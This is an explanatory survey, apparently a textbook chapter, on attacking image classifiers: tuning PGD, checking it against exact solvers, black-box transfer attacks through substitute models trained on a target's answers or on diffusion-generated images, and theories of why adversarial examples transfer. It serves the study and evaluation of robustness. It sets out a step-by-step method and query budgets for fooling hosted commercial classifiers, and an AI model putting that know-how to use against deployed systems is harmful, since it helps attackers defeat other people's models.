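PGD can move a pixel by at most the number of steps times the step size. If that product is smaller than ε, PGD starting from the original input can't reach the edge of the allowed region, and it may do worse than FGSM, which moves to the edge in one step. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found this problem in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* when they tested a small neural network that detects phishing links. They used ten steps of 0.01 at budgets up to 0.30, so no feature could move more than 0.10. Their robustness score, which averages accuracy over all the budgets, was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM, so the stronger attack looked weaker. They confirmed that the settings had caused this by varying the step size.

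With a random start, the steps may have to cover even more distance, because a pixel that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach the opposite edge. On MNIST, most pixels are fully black or fully white, and clipping to valid values leaves them a range of only ε, so 40 steps of 0.01 can cross it when ε is 0.3. A mid-grey pixel has the full 2ε range and could need 60 steps.

With large steps, the attack keeps jumping over the peak, as in the worked example. Common fixed step sizes are ε/4 and ε/10. Gowal and colleagues say that the usual recipe, with signed steps of about ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they tested over a year. They prefer to start with large steps and cut the size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three-quarters. They also replace the sign with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each pixel using a running average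 of past gradients. These settings still need tuning for each model, and Croce and Hein later automated the choice of step size in AutoAttack.

### Restarts

Restarts lower accuracy much more on some networks than on others. On the public MNIST network, 50 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. On an ImageNet network with a budget of 2/255, Wong and colleagues found that going from one restart to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43%.

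Gowal and colleagues attribute this to how smooth the networks are. Their MNIST network behaves erratically around each image, so attacks from different starting points end in different places. The robust CIFAR-10 networks they examined are nearly linear around each image, and adding restarts to ordinary PGD soon stopped helping there. They suggest tuning the other settings with a single restart, then using any remaining computing time for more restarts.

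One restart may be enough to rank models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses five random starts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and keeps the worst result from those ten runs and a one-step attack. In a check on 20 networks, cutting five restarts to one barely changed how they ranked on its PGD-based measure (rank correlation above 0.97). Measuring robust accuracy needs a stronger attack than ranking does, because an extra restart that broke two more images in every hundred on all the networks would leave the ranking unchanged but show that every reported accuracy was two percentage points too high.

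### The choice of loss

The tester chooses which loss PGD tries to increase, and it need not be the loss used in training. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each label a raw score. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it is above zero exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such fixed threshold, and when the model is extremely confident in the correct label, the computed loss can round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then also zero, so PGD does not change the input.

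Cross-entropy and the margin loss work about equally well on most models. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 40 steps of PGD left 93.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 94.0% with a loss from Carlini and Wagner that is close to the margin loss. Targeting particular wrong labels left 92.7%.

Aiming at one wrong label at a time can help because the margin loss uses only whichever wrong label currently scores highest. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input feature and three labels. Moving right makes the first wrong label more likely, but never more likely than the correct one, while moving left makes the second wrong label overtake the correct one. If PGD starts on the right, its loss rises as it moves right, so it ends at the right-hand edge and fails. With two random restarts, PGD succeeds 75% of the time. Their alternative, MultiTargeted, aims each restart at one wrong label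 and always succeeds in this example.

They then compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD, giving each the same number of gradients. On one robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 53.07% and ordinary PGD to 53.70%. On the public MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. This fits their account of smoothness. On a nearly linear network, the main risk is targeting the wrong label, while on a highly nonlinear one the attack gains more from many restarts.

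### Stopping when a run is stuck

Most of the computing time in a PGD test goes to images that the attack never breaks. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps per image on 12 robust models. The median broken image was broken at the third step in eleven of the models and at the second step in the other. The images that survived took up nearly all the remaining computing time.

Many of those runs were repeating a loop of points. With a fixed step size of ε/4 and a start at zero, each pixel can take only nine values (ignoring the clipping to valid pixels), and each step depends only on the current point. A run that returns to an earlier point will therefore repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues store a short fingerprint of every point and stop the run when a fingerprint repeats. The worked example has such a loop, in which the first feature alternates between 0.15 and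 0.25.

Stopping early gave exactly the same robust accuracy on all 12 models. It cut the number of steps by at least about 90% on eight of them and by 42% and 46% on two others. The reduction was less than 2% on the last two, which were trained on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories), because the attack did not loop within 1,000 steps on most surviving images.

A run that loops will never succeed, but the image may still have an adversarial example, as the input in the worked example does. The remaining steps can be used for new random starts, but on seven CIFAR models, using the rest of a 500-step budget this way lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

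### Can the path tell more than the result?

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Under attack at ε = 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively. Yet their average losses rose along nearly the same curve, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. The number of steps before each image was misclassified distinguished the networks better, and Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves are not a measure of robustness.

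The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Durgule recorded the paths at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar loss curves are unsurprising. The 60-point gap appears only at a budget that the curves don't cover. The study is also small, with one dataset, one compact design, 3,000 images per network and a single author. The failure counts are still useful for choosing settings, because an attack that is still causing new misclassifications in its last few steps needs more steps.

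### Checking PGD against exact answers

On small networks, an exact solver can show how far PGD is from the true worst case. For the MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues, PGD overestimated robust accuracy slightly at ε = 0.1, by 1.1 points at 0.2, by 3.1 points at 0.3, and by a wide margin at 0.4. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 51.8%, while the true figure was between 49.8% and 50.2%.

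Those networks had certified training, which might make them unusual targets, but the gap also appears on networks trained against PGD. Wong and colleagues trained one on MNIST and attacked it at ε = 0.1 with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. Its accuracy under attack was 97.66%, while its exact worst-case accuracy was 96.7%. At ε = 0.3, the exact calculation was too large to finish.

Part of the gap comes from faults that a tester can fix. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three known causes of PGD failure on networks with certified training, including losses that had shrunk to zero and points where the network's slope is not well defined. Accuracy fell by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and on one CIFAR-10 network it came within 0.46 percentage points of the verified lower bound.

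PGD can also miss the worst case because of the shape of the allowed region. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example with an MNIST image of an eight at ε = 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight, but an exact solver found one that it classified as a two. That image was in a corner of the region. PGD's fixed steps and repeated projections made it bounce between the edges around the corner without reaching it. PGD would have needed much smaller steps towards the end.

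Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was only just inside the budget, where there is little room to find one. If PGD breaks an image at a budget slightly above ε but not at ε itself, that image is a good candidate for extra restarts.

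## How is a classifier attacked through a substitute model?

A transfer attack runs FGSM or PGD on a substitute model and submits the altered images to the target. This often works because separately trained models share weaknesses. Transfer attacks differ from one another mainly in where the substitute comes from.

### Where the substitute comes from

An attacker can train a substitute on similar data. This requires a labelled collection for the same task, but no contact with the target until the altered images are ready. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on MNIST by training five models of each of several types, each on its own 10,000 digits. They ran FGSM on one model with ε = 0.3 and tested the altered digits on the others. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of each other's adversarial examples, and neural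 networks misclassified at least 49% of each other's. All the digits came from one collection, so the attacker's data closely matched the target's, and an attacker who gathered their own images would probably do worse.

An attacker without labelled data can send inputs to the target classifier, record the labels it returns, and train a substitute on the pairs. This assumes that the target's owner allows an unknown user to make thousands of queries.

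The easiest way to get a substitute model is to download a public pretrained one. This requires no training and no queries, but someone must have published a model for the same task or a similar one, which is likely for everyday photographs but unlikely for a bank's loan records. An attacker can also use several public models at once, an approach that *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) traces to Liu and colleagues.

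Attackers can combine these options, for example by starting from public weights and then training on the target's labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers through queries. They had to infer most of the attackers' assumptions from the experiments, because few of the papers stated them. They also separate three measures of a substitute, which can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly, fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, and transferability is how often adversarial examples that fool it also fool the target.

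### Building a substitute from the target's answers

The best-known query-based method comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The attacker sees only the target's predicted label, not its probabilities, and has no access to the target's design or training data.

The attacker can't simply query everything, because there are about 10 to the power 1,888 possible MNIST images. Papernot and colleagues tried choosing inputs with random noise, but the substitutes didn't learn from them, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. Their method instead starts from a few realistic images and works outwards:

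1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send each new image to the target and record its label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the images and labels so far.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set by taking a small step along the sign of the substitute's Jacobian, and add the new images to the set.
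6. Go back to step 3 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.

The attacker then runs FGSM or another gradient attack on the finished substitute.

The Jacobian is a table of how fast each of the substitute's outputs changes as each input feature changes. The attacker uses only the row for the label that the target gave the image. In symbols, the set after the next round is

S₍ρ₊₁₎ = {x + λ · sign(J[O(x)]) : x in S₍ρ₎} ∪ S₍ρ₎,

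where S₍ρ₎ is the set after ρ rounds, O(x) is the target's label for x, J[O(x)] is that label's row of the substitute's Jacobian at x, and λ is the step size. Suppose the target labels an image 3, and the row for 3 begins (0.4, −2, 0.01). If the first three pixels are all at 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the new image has 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 in those places.

When the substitute outputs probabilities, this step with positive λ is an FGSM step in reverse, because raising the label's probability lowers the cross-entropy loss. It moves toward images that the substitute labels more confidently.

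Papernot and colleagues found that substitutes copied their targets better if λ changed sign every few rounds. On one neural network, changing it every three rounds raised the substitute's fidelity from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggest that steps in a constant direction eventually leave the valid pixel range, where clipping cancels them. Another possible reason is that steps with negative λ are ordinary FGSM steps, so they move toward the boundary between two categories, where the target's labels are most informative. Later attackers have also queried the target with adversarial examples made on the substitute, and *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a review of 44 papers, found that this was the most common way to improve the training data.

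### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set of images, so six rounds starting from 100 seeds produce 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 images. The attacker needs one label for each, which takes 6,400 queries. Ten rounds would take 102,400, which could be expensive and might attract attention.

Reservoir sampling stops the doubling. This standard technique draws a random sample in one pass through a list. It keeps the first κ items, then lets later items replace randomly chosen ones, with a probability that shrinks further down the list, so that every item has the same chance of ending up in the sample. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker makes new images from only κ randomly chosen images per round, so the set grows by κ instead of doubling. With n seeds, the number of queries after ρ rounds falls from n · 2^ρ to

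n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ).

With 100 seeds, three ordinary rounds and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries, about 1/28 of the original number. The substitute copies the classifier somewhat less closely as a result. On the neural network above, its fidelity fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, still higher than the original method achieved without either refinement.

### Attacks on hosted models

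Papernot and colleagues first attacked a model hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks automatically for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had a model with 94.97% accuracy, whose design and weights they couldn't see. Then, as attackers, they started with 150 test digits and trained a substitute over six rounds with λ = 0.1. They ran FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3 for all 10,000 test digits, and the hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits.

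The first substitute was only 81.20% accurate. To check that the result didn't depend on seeds from MNIST, the researchers repeated the attack with 100 digits they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad. The second substitute was only 67.00% accurate, yet the hosted model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

The later rounds did little, at least for accuracy. Each round doubled the training set, which began with 150 seeds. After four rounds, with 2,400 images, the first substitute had reached 80.36% accuracy. Two more rounds brought the set to 9,600 images, and those 7,200 queries added 0.84 points.

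They then trained MNIST models on Amazon's and Google's automated services, and both models reached about 92% accuracy. Starting from 100 seeds, they attacked each model using a logistic regression substitute and a neural network substitute. The table shows the share of altered digits that each hosted model misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
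| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |

Traffic signs were harder to attack. Papernot and colleagues trained a target on 35,000 images of German road signs in 43 categories and attacked it through three substitutes. FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled the substitutes almost every time, but the target misclassified only 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered signs. Two of the substitutes started from 1,000 seed images each. Doubling a set that size six times would have produced 64,000 images, so the attacker would have needed more labels than there were images in the target's training set.

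These experiments showed that an attacker can fool a model without access to its internals. Papernot and colleagues also attacked defended models. Some of these resisted FGSM when it used their own gradients but not when it used a substitute's gradients.

### How much the high numbers mean

The error rates include images that the target would have mislabelled without the attack, but correcting for this changes little. If the digits that MetaMind's model mislabelled before the attack stayed mislabelled, the attack caused errors on about 79% of all digits, or 83% of those the model had originally labelled correctly. Under the same assumption, the second figure is about 96% for Amazon and 88% for Google.

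The size of the changes, ε, matters far more to the attack's success. On MNIST, ε = 0.3 lets the attacker move every pixel by about 76 of the 255 levels. A locally trained MNIST network misclassified 22.35% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25, 75.74% at ε = 0.4 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. As ε grew, MetaMind's model labelled most digits as 4s or 8s, regardless of what they had been, so large changes may have obscured the digits.

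The traffic-sign budget is harder to interpret because Papernot and colleagues divided the images by their standard deviation. If that was about a quarter of the pixel range, ε = 0.3 would be about 0.075 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, more than twice the customary 8/255.

The targets were also easy to attack. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised the error rate of that kind of model to 99.9% with full access and a smaller ε. The 96.19% result against Amazon's model therefore shows that a few hundred queries can replace full access to a very weak model, but it is little evidence about stronger ones.

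The method seems to carry over poorly to harder tasks. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested it against CIFAR-10 models with 150,000 label-only queries and ε = 8/255. The examples fooled the target 7.48% of the time with FGSM and 10.76% with BIM, counting only images the model had originally labelled correctly. Shi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one carefully, but that alone doesn't explain the drop from 84%.

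Papernot and colleagues also concluded that a substitute's accuracy doesn't correlate strongly with how well its examples transfer. They based this on the traffic signs, where the least accurate substitute (60.12%, against 71.42% for the other two) did as well as the others or better. In their MNIST results, however, accuracy and transfer have a correlation of about 0.88 across nine substitute designs attacked at ε = 0.4. Most of that comes from a design identical to the target's, which did best on both measures, and three without convolutional layers, which did worst on both. Among the other five, accuracy didn't predict transfer. An attacker choosing between reasonable designs therefore can't rely on accuracy, although an unsuitable design will probably do badly on both measures.

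### Replacing queries with generated images

To avoid using real images, many later attackers trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, alongside the substitute. *KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator and two substitutes together. It adjusts each generated image until the two substitutes disagree about it, then queries the target for its label, since such images are the most informative.

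This works, but it needs far more queries than the MNIST attacks did. Yang and colleagues used 3 million label-only queries against CIFAR-10 models, equivalent to 60 for each of the dataset's 50,000 training images, and 4 million against CIFAR-100 models. The earlier methods they compared used 8 million and 10 million respectively. The examples Yang and colleagues made with PGD fooled one CIFAR-10 model 99.78% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, untargeted attacks succeeded 78.23% of the time and targeted ones only 15.22%.

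The generator starts untrained, so most of those queries are images that look like noise. Diffusion models, which turn a text description into a realistic picture, have already learned what cats and lorries look like. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) used the public model Stable Diffusion to generate training images for substitutes, and reported higher success with fewer queries than methods that train their own generator.

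Shi and colleagues did most of the training before querying the target. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 200,000 images, with prompts such as "a photo of a cat" for each category. They shrank the images to CIFAR-10 size and trained a substitute on them, using the category in each prompt as the label. Without any queries, the substitute labelled 80.6% of real CIFAR-10 images correctly. With 200,000 queries, it reached 87.86%, compared with about 94% for the target.

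Two experiments suggest that most of this comes from the prompts rather than the queries. When Shi and colleagues skipped the initial training and used only 5,000 queries, the substitute's accuracy was 47.9%. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and reached 49.6% with diffusion-generated images, without using category names. Their attacker has one real image per category and refines the prompts by checking whether the target gives the generated images the intended label. An attacker who knows the category names, and whose generator can draw those categories, therefore needs far fewer queries.

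Fooling the target still took many queries. With 150,000 label-only queries and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the untargeted attacks of Shi and colleagues succeeded 63.54% of the time with FGSM, 66.78% with PGD and 70.79% with BIM. Their abstract reports a 98.68% success rate, but that requires the target to return probabilities. It also reports using 1% of earlier query budgets, but that saving applies to copying the target's accuracy with 5,000 queries, and the attack used 30 times as many.

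Probabilities help an attacker train a substitute because they can change when the label doesn't. In 2018, Hashemi and colleagues exploited this by adding random noise to the images they wanted to alter and training a substitute on the target's raw scores for the noisy copies. A little noise rarely changes the label, so an attacker who saw only labels would learn almost nothing from these copies, but one with access to the scores could see which classes the noise made more or less likely.

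The savings also depend on which images the generator can produce. Zhuang and colleagues copied a satellite-image classifier that was 98.2% accurate, and their copy reached 65.9%. A competing method that prompted with only the category names reached 51.2%, partly because its images didn't look like satellite views. Zhuang and colleagues also report that medical images are difficult when the diffusion model has little knowledge of the subject. *Power of Diversity* reports that generators often produce images too similar to one another to be useful for copying a complex target.

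None of the accuracy figures can be used as a measure of attack success. Zhuang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how many queries a transfer attack would need. Shi and colleagues measured both accuracy and attack success, and found that success rose quickly in the first five passes of the initial training, then fell while accuracy kept rising. They recommend stopping training early if the aim is to fool the target.

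Generated images shift much of the computation from the target to the attacker. At 50 processing steps per image, Shi and colleagues' 200,000 images took 10 million steps of the diffusion model, but the attacker can reuse them against any model with the same categories. The target's owner also sees less evidence of the attack. *Model-Guardian* (2025) proposes detecting these attacks by the traces that image generators leave in their pictures. Such a detector can examine only submitted images, so it would miss any training done before the first query.

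## Why do adversarial examples carry over from one model to another?

In one attack on MetaMind's hosted model, a substitute model that misclassified a third of ordinary digits still produced altered digits that fooled the target almost four times in five. The two models shared neither weights nor training data. FGSM and PGD follow only the substitute's input gradient, so the attack must have worked because that gradient resembled the target's. Researchers have a simple formula for how similar the gradients must be for an attack to work, but they disagree about why separately trained models come to resemble each other.

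### Gradient alignment

Suppose an attacker finds a change δ̂ on the substitute and adds it to an image x. For small changes, the target's loss rises by about

g · δ̂ = g₁δ̂₁ + g₂δ̂₂ + … + gₙδ̂ₙ,

the inner product of the change with g, the target's own input gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change on the substitute is a step of length ε along the substitute's gradient, ĝ. The target's loss then rises by

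ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and ĝ. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, point out that a white-box attack would raise it by ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing a pixel helps the attacker if the substitute's and target's gradients have the same sign there, and hurts otherwise. In the earlier FGSM example, the target's gradient is (3, −0.5, 0.01) and ε = 0.03. Suppose the substitute's gradient is (1, 2, −1), so the signs agree only on the first feature. The target's loss still rises by 0.03 × (3 − 0.5 − 0.01), or about 0.075, because its gradient is largest on that feature. This is 71% of the white-box increase of 0.105.

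An attack can transfer even when the two models' gradients are poorly aligned. Two random directions among the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so if the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's, following it does about 11 times as much damage as random noise of the same length. Attackers also tend to be allowed larger perturbations than they need. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, FGSM needed an average change of about one level per pixel to fool an ImageNet classifier, while transfer studies on such classifiers often allow 16. If the loss were linear over that range, an attack could lose nine-tenths of its effect in the transfer and still succeed.

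Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each substitute on 5,900 others, and never queried the targets. They used six kinds of model, each in a more complex version and a simpler one with stronger limits on its weights or depth. When a substitute's gradients aligned better with the target's, its adversarial examples came closer to matching the damage of a white-box attack. Substitutes trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it.

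The size of the target's gradients, ‖g‖ in the formula, also mattered. Within each kind of model, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Another factor was how much the substitute's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, the attacker may find a maximum that exists only in that substitute. Simpler models had losses that varied less, and they made better substitutes on average.

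An attacker can't measure gradient alignment, because that requires the target's gradients. The formula also doesn't explain why the gradients of separate models should align.

### A linear part in common

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so networks that resemble it would have similar gradients and make similar mistakes.

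Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because neural networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which is not. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network was wrong, it did so 54.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. The linear model agreed more often, as they predicted, but the RBF network also agreed far more often than chance. They think the RBF network has a strong linear component too, and they accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

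Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found stronger evidence without using a substitute model. They took MNIST 3s and 7s and shifted each image by an ℓ2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average image to the other's. The digits stayed easy to read, although some showed faint traces of another digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

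That attack uses only two average images. Tramèr and colleagues also found that any linear or quadratic model whose weights didn't line up with the difference between the averages had low accuracy on this task. Models of these types therefore can't learn the task well without also becoming vulnerable to the attack. The convolutional network was the most accurate model and the least affected, so the linear account probably explains less about the networks people use for photographs.

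### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Adversarial examples would transfer less easily if models shared only one adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues studied how many separate directions fool a model, and how many of those also fool another. They proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. If the largest allowed perturbation along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as an error requires, a direction with a cosine of 0.2 is enough, and there can be up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions of this kind.

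"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, on two fully connected MNIST networks, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the substitute, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. Random changes within the space that these directions span fooled the substitute 99% of the time and the target 89%. These tests used a generous ℓ2 budget of 5, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 0.18. On two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the substitute and only 2.24 transferred on average, so the figure of 25 shared dimensions describes only the simpler, fully connected networks.

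They also measured how far a test digit lies from each model's decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit, even in directions unrelated to an attack. An image moved well past the substitute's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's as well. In the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two undefended networks were 0.32 apart, compared with 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. The substitute's boundary was 1.64 from the digit, so a change of length 5 easily crossed both.

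### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between models to the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives every allowed change to the input. Some features are useful but not robust, such as, perhaps, a faint texture that is common in cat photographs and that a small change can add or remove. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so separate models learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that manipulates those features fools all of them.

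The main experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a different label, then recorded that wrong label as the correct one. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", so to a person the whole collection looks mislabelled. A new network trained on this collection was then tested on ordinary images with their true labels. It scored 63.3% when the new labels had been chosen at random, whereas guessing would score 10%.

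A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that some ordinary, robust cat features had leaked into the altered images. Every image from a given category received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7% on real images, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also applied to real cats.

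They then trained five network designs on the second collection, which they had made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The designs that scored higher on ordinary images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that accuracy on ordinary images and vulnerability to transferred examples both depend on learning the same fragile features. They also cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples designed not to transfer and found that a model couldn't learn the task from them.

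Tramèr and colleagues showed that transfer can disappear when models learn different features. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. They then added a value to each of two centre pixels, with the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. Only the quadratic model could use this signal, because the signal depends on the product of the two pixels. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither one's adversarial examples worked on the other. A model can therefore be vulnerable to direct attack even if adversarial examples from a particular substitute model don't fool it.

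### Crowded representations

A newer explanation is based on superposition. Networks often represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and raising one feature partly raises or lowers others. An attacker can exploit the overlaps by slightly changing many unrelated features, which together shift the score for the wrong label.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control how crowded the features were. Each network compressed its inputs through a narrow layer, then decided which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. When they made the layer as wide as the number of groups, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples.

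How often attacks transferred depended on the correlations in the data. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, networks with different random starts arranged the groups differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations ran through all the groups, every network had to arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Experimenters can therefore make models more or less similar by changing the correlations in the data.

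Those transfer rates come from the small synthetic networks. On CIFAR-10 image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlaps between categories predicted which categories an attack would disturb. The correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten categories through two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they used ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. Logistic regression supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since it has no narrow layer and its adversarial examples transfer very well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also calls superposition "at least one causal factor", and suggests that the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues worked because the changes to them contained overlapping mixtures of useful features.

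### Transfer between different kinds of model

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used MNIST to test whether adversarial examples made for one kind of model also fool other kinds. They trained five models on the same 50,000 digits: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples), a decision tree (which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which uses the labels of the most similar training digits). A sixth model combined the predictions of the five by majority vote. They made adversarial examples on each of the five and tested them on all six.

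Transfer rates are comparable only if the attacks change the inputs by similar amounts. The study used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the neural network, the logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier, and adjusted a separate attack on the support vector machine to match. The changes to inputs for these four models averaged 11.5%, measured by the total change over all pixels. The decision-tree attack couldn't be adjusted, and its changes averaged only 1.05%, so low transfer from the tree may only reflect smaller changes.

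The decision tree was the easiest model to fool, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on where the examples came from. The neural network was the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%. These ranges appear to include tests of each model on its own adversarial examples, so the ranges for transfer between models may be narrower. Digits altered to fool the logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. Voting gave limited protection, since the same digits fooled the vote 44.14% of the time.

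The linear account fits the transfer of adversarial examples between logistic regression and the support vector machine, which are both linear here. It fits the neural network less well, though a larger ε would have raised that network's errors considerably.

Trees differ because they have no useful gradient to align with. Demontis and colleagues examined random forests, which combine many trees, and found a tree that checked whether a particular pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the result of the check. Attacks that alter nearly every pixel are likely to change the result of at least one such check on every path through a tree. The forests were much more robust when Demontis and colleagues attacked malware detectors and could change only a few features at a time. Trees this sensitive to small changes would probably also fail on random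 noise, so their high error rates are weak evidence that different kinds of model share weaknesses.

### Which predictions about substitutes fail

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that substitutes whose training had stopped early produced stronger transfer attacks than substitutes with the same design and training as the target. They also beat the strongest earlier method by seven to ten percentage points. This is unexpected if transfer depends on resemblance between the models. A tester who treats a copy of the target's design and training as the worst case will therefore overestimate the target's robustness to transfer attacks. The result fits more easily with Demontis and colleagues' finding about steady losses if undertrained networks are smoother.

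The fragile-features account does not easily explain results from robust substitutes. Adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on fragile features, so examples made on such a model should transfer worse. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that they transfer better, and interpreted this as a sign that robust features are more universal than fragile ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, confirmed the effect on 2,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/255. They made the examples on four network designs, each trained both normally and adversarially, and tested them on eight larger designs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

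| Substitute's training | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained models are less accurate even without an attack, which explains some of the 13.16% but not most of it, because the same targets still scored 48.09% on examples from standard substitutes. The table is also hard to explain with the alignment formula. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks work better from robust models to standard ones than the reverse. The size of the target's gradients can explain this, since robust models have smaller gradients. But then robust targets should also resist attacks from robust substitutes, and they resist those worst of all. That would require robust models to align with one another far better than standard models do, or their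 smoother losses to let an attack keep its effect over a longer distance.

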